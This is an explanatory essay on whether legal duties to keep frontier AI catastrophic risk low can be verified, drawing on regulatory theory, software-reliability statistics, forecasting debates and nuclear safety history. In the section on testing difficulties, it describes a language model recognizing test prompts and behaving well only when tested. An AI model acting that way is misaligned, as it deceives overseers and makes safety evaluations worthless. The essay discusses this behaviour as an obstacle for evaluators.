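# Can outcome-based AI safety duties be verified when catastrophic risk cannot be measured?

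## What is an outcome-based duty, and how is it normally checked?

An outcome-based duty, also called a goal-based duty or performance standard, is a legal duty that requires a firm to achieve a result but lets it choose how. Governments have long used such duties to limit pollution and raise the fuel economy of cars. In AI regulation, they are discussed mainly for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and catastrophic risk (the chance that an AI system causes very large harm, such as mass deaths). A law could require developers to keep that chance acceptably low and let them decide how. Critics object that nobody can measure that chance, so in practice compliance would rest on the developer's own assertion. Judging this criticism requires knowing how regulators check such duties in ordinary cases.

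### The parts of a checkable duty

A limit on a factory's sulfur dioxide emissions is a standard example of an outcome-based duty, and it appears in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of a 2018 US study on regulating hazardous industries. Checking such a limit takes four things. The law must name a quantity, in this case the amount of sulfur dioxide that leaves the stack over a given period. Engineers must agree on a way to measure it. The law must set a maximum for that quantity. Someone other than the firm must also be able to take the measurement. For example, an inspector can put an instrument in the stack and compare the reading with the one the factory reported.

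An older account by Hemenway, repeated in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019), has three parts: a requirement (the rule's aim, in words), a criterion (the number) and a test (the method of assessment). It doesn't specify who runs the test, perhaps because anyone with the right instrument can test a physical emission. The same can't be assumed for AI models, so the independent measurer should be a separate part.

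Even a good outcome-based duty takes a lot of work to set up. Montgomery and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cary Coglianese on the US Environmental Protection Agency's limits on nitrogen oxides from engines. The agency wanted to let manufacturers choose how to meet the limits, so it had to prescribe the emissions test in extraordinary detail. Refining the protocol took decades, and manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to keep up with it. The test gives the agency a number it can dispute, and it can still threaten to withhold a certificate when the industry's own experts think an engine has passed.

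Suppose a law requires an AI developer to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. On paper, the limit can be defined as a risk threshold, which is a maximum probability of harm of a given size over a given period. An invented example is "no more than one chance in a million per year of an event that kills a thousand people." However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the usual criterion is a capability threshold, a level of capability that triggers extra safeguards when a model reaches it. Many organizations also assess marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to some baseline, but they choose different baselines, so two developers can both report a small marginal risk while referring to different quantities.

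The threshold is missing too. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, notes that no major jurisdiction has publicly set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, whereas aviation uses one in a billion. This is the least serious of the gaps because a legislature could fill it by choosing a number.

The lack of a method of measurement is much harder to repair. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) points out that changes in the risk of rare disasters seldom show up in incident data, even in industries with accident records, and AI catastrophe has no such record. Without a method, nobody can check a risk estimate by taking a second measurement. An outsider can test a model, but the results only show what the model did in the test, and somebody still has to turn them into a probability of catastrophe.

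With so much missing, the duty comes close to "Be safe." A member of Montgomery's group often heard people at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, call that the purest performance standard.

### Other ways to write a safety rule

A prescriptive rule requires a firm to take specific measures. Montgomery and colleagues contrast an outcome-based emissions limit for cars with a prescriptive rule that every car must have a particular type of catalytic converter. Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan for, document and manage its risks, without specifying measures or results. An example is a rule that a pipeline operator must set up a safety management program and revise it regularly.

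A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain first formally introduced the method in 1965 for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). There, the plant operator writes the case and the regulator decides whether it is sound. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* places the method within goal-setting regulation, where the authorities set a goal and the firm argues that it has met it. The National Academies classify it as management-based regulation. Both classifications are defensible, because the goal is an outcome but the regulator reviews an argument.

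The National Academies also classify rules by how much of a problem they address, and for AI this distinction matters more than the labels. The sulfur dioxide limit covers one measurable contributor to a larger problem. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. People call both "outcome-based", but a general duty like the one in the workplace act has no number for an inspector to check, and it works largely through penalties after something goes wrong. A duty to keep the risk of AI catastrophe acceptably low is a general duty in this sense.

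### Why outcome duties appeal, and why Coglianese and Crum doubt them

Many people still prefer outcome duties for frontier AI because fixed technical requirements become outdated quickly. Montgomery and colleagues give the example of car headlights. If an infrared system became cheaper, a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark would let carmakers use it, but a rule that every car must have lights would stand in the way. A 1993 US executive order directed agencies to specify performance objectives instead of methods where they could, and every later administration had kept that instruction when Montgomery and colleagues wrote.

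The case against prescriptive rules is stronger for AI. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Regulating Multifunctionality* that a prescriptive AI rule would have to specify details such as which algorithms are permitted and how to train them, and that no regulator could realistically know enough to write it. Even the firms that build these models are often surprised by what the models can do.

Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, do not think outcome duties are the answer. In their account, a performance standard works when the regulator can specify the problem in advance, measure the outcome precisely and test for compliance. Narrow uses of AI can meet those conditions. *Leashes, not guardrails* gives the example of an AI-assisted braking system, which can take the same test as any other brakes. General-purpose models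 mostly cannot meet the conditions, because nobody can list all their uses beforehand. Coglianese and Crum describe a restaurant that uses such a model to pass orders to the kitchen, which seems harmless until the restaurant lets the same model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies. A performance standard written for passing on orders does not cover allergy questions.

This argument depends on the variety of possible harms, so it is partly weaker for a duty that covers only catastrophe, where a regulator has fewer kinds of harm to consider. The measurement condition still applies in full, and it is harder to meet for catastrophe than for allergy advice, where a regulator could at least collect and count wrong answers.

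Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based regulation. Developers would have to identify the risks of their models, set up procedures to control them, document changes and submit to audits by government or third parties. The regulator would not need detailed knowledge of every model, and the rules would suffer less from what they call "regulatory decay", which they expect to affect both prescriptive rules and performance standards as the technology changes. However, rules of this type do not require a firm to show that it has fewer major accidents. They rest on the presumption that steady attention to risk makes accidents less likely, "even if that reduction may not be provable empirically", as the National Academies put it. A regulator using this approach can check that a plan exists and that the firm follows it, but does not check the outcome.

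### Regulatory markets

Other writers want governments to keep responsibility for setting outcomes. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, object that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, required firms to manage risk without making a policy choice about how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield was then at the University of Toronto and OpenAI, and Clark was at Anthropic. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes, either as metrics or as broader principles. It licenses private regulators, which must show that their methods achieve those outcomes, and requires AI companies to buy services from one of them. The private regulators write requirements, build monitoring technology and collect fines. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a license.

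Licensing private regulators is meant to draw private money and talent into regulatory technology, which Hadfield and Clark doubt the public sector can develop itself. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because their licenses would require them to achieve the mandated outcomes.

That condition can be met only if the government can check outcomes, and in Hadfield and Clark's examples it can. It tracks accident rates for self-driving cars, samples bank transactions to look for money laundering, and attacks drone software to see whether the defenses hold. With a catastrophe that has never happened, the government has no such way to tell a careful private regulator from a lax one. Private regulators, which sell their services to the companies they regulate, are then left to compete on price. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that intermediaries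 can fail, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. They attribute both failures to governments that neglected their oversight, a problem they think more money and better law could fix. They also say that the model will not suit every setting.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which builds on the same idea, would let lawmakers set targets later, once data on harms have accumulated. Its example is the number of incidents that cause property damage or physical injury. This approach is sensible for common harms, but data on a catastrophe would arrive too late to be useful.

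Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, provide for state-credentialed independent verification organizations, which look a little like private regulators. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), developers do not have to hire one, and the audits that the laws cover assess the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. They do not measure the level of harm.

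### Penalties after the event

A legislature might also skip the checking and punish a developer whose system causes a catastrophe. Coglianese and Crum grant one advantage of liability, that the regulator does not have to know in advance what will go wrong. But a court has to be convinced that the firm acted improperly, and it may have to decide who is responsible among the developer, the supplier of the training data, the company that adapted the model and the person who used it. Proving that one of them caused the harm can be hard when the model's behavior does not follow human intuition.

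The threat of a penalty is also a weak deterrent for very large harms. The National Academies observe that firms may underestimate their liability because they believe the accident will not happen, and that bankruptcy and insurance limit what they can lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) is more hopeful that insurers can push firms toward safety, and sees the most potential in certain catastrophic accidents, where firms' incentives are most distorted. It still finds that tort law largely sets the bounds of what insurers can do, and that insurance struggles with long-tail risks. An insurer would also want some estimate of the same unmeasured probability before setting a premium. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds a related problem with ordinary supervision in fields such as finance and data protection, where looking back at what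 went wrong becomes an ineffective way to manage risk once AI systems act on their own.

Even if courts worked perfectly and every developer could pay, penalties imposed after a catastrophe would be a poor check on a duty to keep risk below a set level. Suppose the law allows a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catastrophe per year and a developer's actual risk is one in a hundred. That developer is a hundred times over the limit, but it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and so without a penalty. A developer well within the limit could still cause a catastrophe through bad luck.

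### The objection in four steps

The critics' case against outcome-based duties for catastrophic risk comes to this:

1. The duty fixes a level of risk.
2. Nobody can measure that level.
3. The only figure available is the developer's own.
4. So the regulator can confirm only that the developer made a claim.

Defenders of such duties dispute different steps of the argument. Some want to use a proxy outcome, which is a measurable stand-in for a result that nobody can measure, or a leading indicator, which tends to worsen before serious harm occurs. If the law sets its limit on the proxy, the duty no longer fixes a level of risk, so step 1 no longer applies. If the regulator treats the indicator as evidence about the risk, the dispute is over step 2. The National Academies favor collecting data on near misses but warn that these data may not track major accidents closely enough to support enforceable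 limits.

People who rely on outside assessors (bodies other than the developer and the regulator that test models or review safety claims) dispute step 3. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the two California laws, gave the popular version of their argument in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". An assessor can give a second opinion on the developer's figure, but that opinion is not necessarily a measurement, so step 2 may still hold.

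The remaining reply is that the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true, because a regulator can have regulatory discretion, the legal freedom to accept or reject a case on its own judgment within limits set by law and the courts. Such a regulator can do more than confirm that someone made a claim. It can read a safety case and refuse it because the argument is bad. It is harder to say whether the refusal would survive a court challenge when the two sides have no agreed number for the risk.

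## Why can the probability of an AI catastrophe not be measured?

Step 2 of the critics' argument is that nobody can measure the level of risk. This is weaker than the claim that nobody can estimate the risk, or that nobody knows anything about it. For example, nobody has measured the probability of a large asteroid impact, because too few have been observed to count how often they happen. But scientists can estimate it by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) explain in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) puts the experts' estimate at about one in a billion per year.

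People can also know something about a risk without having an estimate of it. A developer who finds that a new model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus has learned that the risk went up, even if nobody can estimate how high it was before or is now. Of the three claims, the critics need only the one about measurement, which is the easiest to defend.

The word "probability" has two meanings, which causes part of the confusion. It can mean a frequency, or how often something happens over many cases, such as crashes per million flights. It can also mean a degree of belief, or how strongly someone expects an event given the evidence, such as a 30% chance that a particular bill will pass. The bill comes up for a vote only once, so there are no repeated cases to count. Anyone can measure a frequency by collecting enough cases, but finding out a degree of belief requires asking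 the person who holds it.

If probability means frequency, the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is well defined, but no one has the data to estimate it. If it means degree of belief, the estimate can differ from person to person. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, a student paper that draws on the legal scholar Julia Black, concludes that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, where nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact, rather than "risks" in the usual sense.

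### What a clean record can show

AI systems have run for years without a catastrophe. This is some evidence about how likely one is, and statisticians have a simple rule for calculating how much.

If n independent trials each have the same unknown probability p of producing an event, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, since any larger p would make a clean record even less likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. For example, 300 trials without an event give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 100.

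To show with 95% confidence, from its deployment record alone, that an AI system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, someone would have to observe about 30,000 comparable years of deployment without one. Developers replace their leading models within months, and even a full year without a catastrophe would show only that the annual risk was below 95%. Ten such years would lower that bound to about 26%.

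Having millions of users doesn't let a developer verify the limit any sooner, because the limit applies to the whole deployment. Ten million users produce tens of thousands of user-years of data in a single day, but if the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year for all of them together, each user's share is 1 in 100 billion. Showing that each user stays within that share takes 300 billion user-years, which ten million users would need 30,000 years to produce.

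### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft and nuclear plants. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a typical requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that good fails about once in ten billion hours. With one copy under test, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average to appear. With ten copies running at once, about as many as test budgets allowed, it would take 114,000 years. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and one failure is too few for a satisfactory statistical test.

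Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid the wait, and neither worked. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They tried this with data on six programs and estimated that finding the last bug that needed fixing would alone take about 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other way was redundancy, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer goes with the majority. If the versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates and get a very low rate of joint failure from modest amounts of testing. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. Modest testing cannot rule out these excess joint failures either. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours, independence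 would predict a joint failure once in ten billion hours. Even if the true rate were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably show none.

AI developers are also tempted to multiply failure rates when they stack safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its output and monitoring accounts. The result is reassuring only if whatever gets past one safeguard is no more likely than usual to get past the others.

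Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit by treating probability as degree of belief. In their example, an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and then sees it run for some period without failing should give even odds that it will run for the same period again without failing. Applied to an AI system, three years without a failure would justify only 50% confidence in three more.

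An observer who starts with an opinion can end up more confident, but the confidence comes mostly from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a buyer wants a 50% chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. The buyer essentially has to believe the program has that chance before the test starts.

One source for such a belief is the developer's track record. With no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate, if all n of its past products met the requirement, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twenty successes out of twenty, the next product still has a 1 in 22 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because the next product may not resemble the earlier ones. The calculation also assumes that someone could tell whether the earlier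 products met the requirement, which is in dispute for catastrophic AI risk.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) finds that the basic message of the pair's earlier work is still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated testing possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test setup itself was trustworthy. The paper also corrects readers who thought the earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what can be shown. The limit depends on the system, and some nuclear protection software can in principle consist of a few lines of code. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the widely used safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

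### What makes AI harder to test than aircraft software

In one respect, AI looks easier to test. Butler and Finelli found that testing can succeed when a system receives inputs rarely in use but can process test inputs quickly. They calculated that engineers could test a system in 16 days if it acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. An AI developer can also test quickly, by running millions of prompts before release. If three million prompts produce no dangerous answer, then by the rule of three the failure rate is below one in a million per prompt, with 95% confidence.

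Even within this bound, a service that handles a billion prompts a day could fail a thousand times daily. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the test prompts are a fair sample of those the model will receive in use. Littlewood and Strigini openly set that question aside to do their mathematics, but it can't be set aside for AI.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) tested how much a prompt's wording affects a model's safety score. They took 160 dangerous requests from a published safety test and wrote each in 20 ways that kept the meaning and changed only details such as capital letters or instruction format. They gave these prompts to 11 language models and used another model to judge whether each answer was a proper refusal. The safety score varied by at least 5% between wordings for most models, and by as much as 20% for one. The models were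 fairly small, so the figures may not apply to the most capable systems.

One proposed explanation is that nobody has a theory of which features of a prompt determine a model's answer, so a good result on one set of prompts doesn't limit how badly the model could do on another. Engineers do understand which factors matter in a car crash, so a car that survives a crash at 100 km/h should survive one at any lower speed.

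The model also changes after testing. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that repairing a program may introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the repaired version for a long time before they can trust it as much as the old one. AI developers revise models constantly, and users build on them. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, notes that people can enhance a model after release by adding software around it or giving it more computing time per answer, and that several models, each below the danger threshold, might exceed it in combination. A clean record for the model as tested is therefore weak evidence that revised, enhanced or combined models are safe.

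Some people want to cause harm, and they adapt to a system's defences, whereas turbulence does not adapt to an autopilot. A misuser tries one request after another until something works and may then tell others. These attempts are not independent trials, and the failure rate on an average prompt is no longer the relevant figure. Developers try to anticipate misuse through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, but Kasirzadeh says the testers may be less skilled than real malicious actors.

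Finally, a language model can notice signs that it is being tested, such as an implausible scenario or a question written like an exam. If it then behaves differently, the results from those tests don't show how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. Then only the other 30,000 of the three million clean prompts are evidence about ordinary use, and the bound weakens from one in a million to 1 in 10,000. To correct for this, the developer would need to know what share of the tests the model recognized, which more testing of the same kind doesn't reveal.

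### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Without a usable record, a developer has to argue that the risk is low, for instance from what the model is unable to do. Ord and colleagues, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, showed why a very low figure from such an argument is hard to accept even when the argument looks excellent. The figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. To get the overall probability, one has to add the case where it isn't. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the formula is:

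P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose a developer argues that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and the risk in that case is 1 in 100, then the total risk is about 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the developer refined the argument until it gave one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

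Ord and colleagues used the retraction of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often careful arguments are flawed. One study they cite estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They say an argument can be flawed because the background theory is wrong, because the model built from it leaves something out, or because someone has made a mistake in the calculations. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15.

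Their main test case was particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. A safety study for an American accelerator used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one such disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere in the argument, far higher than the study's figure. The argument did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. The accelerator had run for five years before anyone noticed, though correcting the flaw did not change the physicists' conclusion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to the courts and mentions a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 1 in 10^40. That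 number is of little use to a judge when the chance of a mistake in deriving it is so much larger.

Any doubt about a claimed risk of one in a billion pushes the estimate up, because the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. Ord and colleagues argue that independent arguments reduce this problem, in answer to the objection that no risk would ever be acceptable because no argument is certain. In the example above, a second argument with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed would make the chance that both are flawed one in a million, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 100 million. But two arguments that rest on the same tests of the same model can fail together, which is the same problem that defeated software redundancy.

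The formula matters less if the law's limit is loose, but compliance still depends on two matters of judgment, the chance of a flaw in the safety argument and the risk if there is one. The developer in the example, with a total of 1 in 100,000, would comfortably meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. That total assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, which comes from published science in general, and safety arguments for AI have neither the theory that physicists could draw on nor a long history of correction. If the chance of a flaw were 1 in 10, which doesn't seem absurd for such a new kind of argument, the total would be 1 in 1,000 and the developer would exceed the limit.

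### How far forecasts differ

People do give such judgments, and they are far apart. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of predicting political and economic events) spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind up to 2024, and report these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

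| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of eight, and the experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. Few participants changed their minds, though the organizers paid them for persuading others. These estimates are opinions from 2022, before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

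These gaps are wide enough that whether a developer has broken the law could depend on which group's forecast is used. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' median comes to about 1 in 2,600 per year, and the superforecasters' median to about 1 in 20,000. A legal limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would lie between them. The comparison is rough, since the forecasts cover all AI systems together and count only extinction. But adding other catastrophes or dividing the risk among developers would not bring the two groups closer.

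Estimates also depend on how a forecaster combines uncertain inputs. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates calculated a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence. He wrote it for an essay contest that, by his account, worked with a range of 7% to 35%. He mainly argued that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. If half of the plausible assumptions imply a risk of 0.1% and the other half 10%, the average is about 5%, which neither half supports.

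### Are such forecasts fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". They see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. The first is to point to past cases, as an insurer does, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. The second is to use a theory of how the system works, as an astronomer does to predict an asteroid's path, but AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, which nobody can model that way. Risk modelers are trying to fill this gap by breaking catastrophes down into scenarios and putting a number on each step. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

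Forecasts based on judgment can still earn trust through a track record, as they have for elections and wars. One argument is that this fails for rare events. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet the two would score almost the same on everyday questions. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore almost no evidence that someone's estimate of a tiny risk is right.

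They also suspect that forecasts run too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to enter the field. Their objection is ultimately political. A government that restricts people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and an unexplained probability does not provide one. They do not object to companies or researchers using forecasts for their own purposes.

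Within weeks, Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone in the debate makes forecasts, including people who call the risk "negligible", and that numbers make disagreements clearer than words. In her example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and both become more worried after a huge AI-assisted cyberattack. The first person, who had given the attack a 1% chance, now puts the risk at one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, not one in a million. But this rather supports her case, since nobody could have caught the inconsistency if the person had only said "very unlikely".

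Hickman's best evidence is a question that Metaculus opened in December 2021 on whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecasters' combined estimate was 34% on December 15, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, while some newspapers were still saying that Russia wouldn't invade. The invasion began on February 24. This is a good example of forecasting a singular event, but the question was settled within three months and the probabilities were never tiny, so it doesn't answer the objection about track records. Her claim that the numbers matter less than finding the events that ought to raise alarm is more convincing.

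Others have replied that a government has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) made this argument before the essay appeared. It compared AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to support their warnings. Risk managers commonly have to work with rough and contested expert probabilities, and doing nothing is also a choice. In the comments on the essay, which the newsletter AI Snake Oil published, Aryeh Englander added that if the forecasts are unreliable, nobody can confidently say that restrictions are unnecessary either.

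In a similar dispute among engineers, Littlewood and Strigini defended the use of probabilities for software against those who saw them as a temptation to self-delusion and wanted to drop them altogether. They wrote that probability is the natural way to express doubt, and that showing when there is little ground for confidence in a system is a benefit of the method.

These replies are persuasive for setting priorities, where it may be enough to know that a risk is plausibly far too high. But to enforce a limit of 1 in 10,000, a regulator has to defend its own estimate against the developer's, and given the objection about track records, it cannot show that its forecaster is better. A developer that offers a forecast of one in a million as proof of compliance cannot show that its number is right either.

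## What happened when other industries set a maximum probability?

Nuclear regulators, aviation authorities, the Dutch state and space agencies have all set a maximum probability for a disaster too rare to measure by counting. In each case, someone had to show compliance by calculation. The Dutch produced a figure that outsiders can check, at least in a limited sense. The limit for spacecraft depended on factors nobody knew.

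### Nuclear power: a goal, not a license limit

Before the 1970s, American regulators judged reactors without calculating probabilities. They imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about each one and required several layers of protection. By 1975 the country's roughly 50 commercial reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record showed only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a core melt was below about 1 in 67 per reactor per year of operation.

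That October the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a far lower figure. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the chance at about 1 in 20,000. The team started from an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and drew an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. For each system it then drew a fault tree, which works backward from the system's failure to the pump failures, valve failures and operator errors that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates, so the team could calculate a rate for a whole system that had never failed. It then added up the probabilities of the paths that ended in melted fuel to get the total.

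A large release of radioactivity can happen only if the fuel melts, so the analysts knew which event to work back from. They conceded that they could not prove they had found every way the fuel could melt. They also warned readers not to multiply their figure by the 1,000 reactors that might be running in 2000, because later reactors would differ from the ones they had studied.

The method's weak point is that it multiplies probabilities, which assumes, as with redundant software, that the parts fail independently. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recalls that in 1966 General Electric calculated a one-in-a-million yearly chance of catastrophic failure by assuming that three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years. The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at Japan's Fukushima plant at once. If each generator had a 1 in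 10 chance of failing in a given year and the failures were independent, the chance of losing exactly 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Critics attacked the 1975 study, and the NRC asked an outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and its application a pioneering step, but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. The study had dealt poorly with failures that share a cause, which lowered the figure, and had given no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, which raised it. The reviewers were certain only that the study had greatly understated its margin of error, though they could not say by how much. They advised analysts who lack adequate data to state the limits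 of their knowledge, "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable".

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* defended the study but agreed with its critics about the margin of error. It concluded that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

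According to *NRC's Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's later web history of the study, the commission accepted the review and told its staff to use the method with caution. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979, then restored the method's standing. Although nobody could vouch for its estimate of total risk, the 1975 study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important sources of risk, and both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months earlier that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this finding.

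After the accident, the NRC decided to define how safe a reactor should be. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 NRC history, describes the two health objectives in the agency's 1986 policy. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The 1975 study estimated an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600, so the first objective works out to roughly 1 in 1.6 million a year.

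The better-known number is the core-damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The commission included it in a trial version of the policy in 1983 but left it out in 1986. In 1990 the commission called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the rules on accident prevention. A plant's owner calculates the plant's core-damage frequency using a method developed from the 1975 one, and NRC staff review the work when the owner relies on it. The NRC did not at first require this calculation, but by 1995 most owners had done one, with varying quality.

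The commission refused to turn these numbers into license conditions. In 1990 it said that the uncertainties were still too large. Another reason was that American law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which the commission decides case by case and presumes when a plant complies with its technical rules. During the goals' 1983 trial period, the commission barred parties from litigating them in its hearings. A plant therefore keeps its license by meeting requirements that an inspector can check, and the commission uses the goals to judge whether those requirements as a whole are strict enough.

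The benchmark still affects decisions about particular plants. In 1997 NRC staff proposed that the owner of a plant whose estimate exceeds 1 in 10,000 should propose only changes that lower the estimate or leave it unchanged. This depends less on the estimate's accuracy than a limit would, since the same model produces the figures before and after the change, and some of its errors should cancel out.

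The 1986 policy also suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large." NRC staff spent years looking for a definition and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent. The NRC left sabotage out of the 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring the risk.

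### How the record of core melts compares

Raju counted eight commercial reactors worldwide that had suffered a significant fuel meltdown by the end of 2012, in about 15,247 reactor-years of operation. That is about one meltdown per 1,900 reactor-years, or one per 2,500 if the three Fukushima meltdowns count as one accident. Both rates are roughly four to five times the NRC's benchmark.

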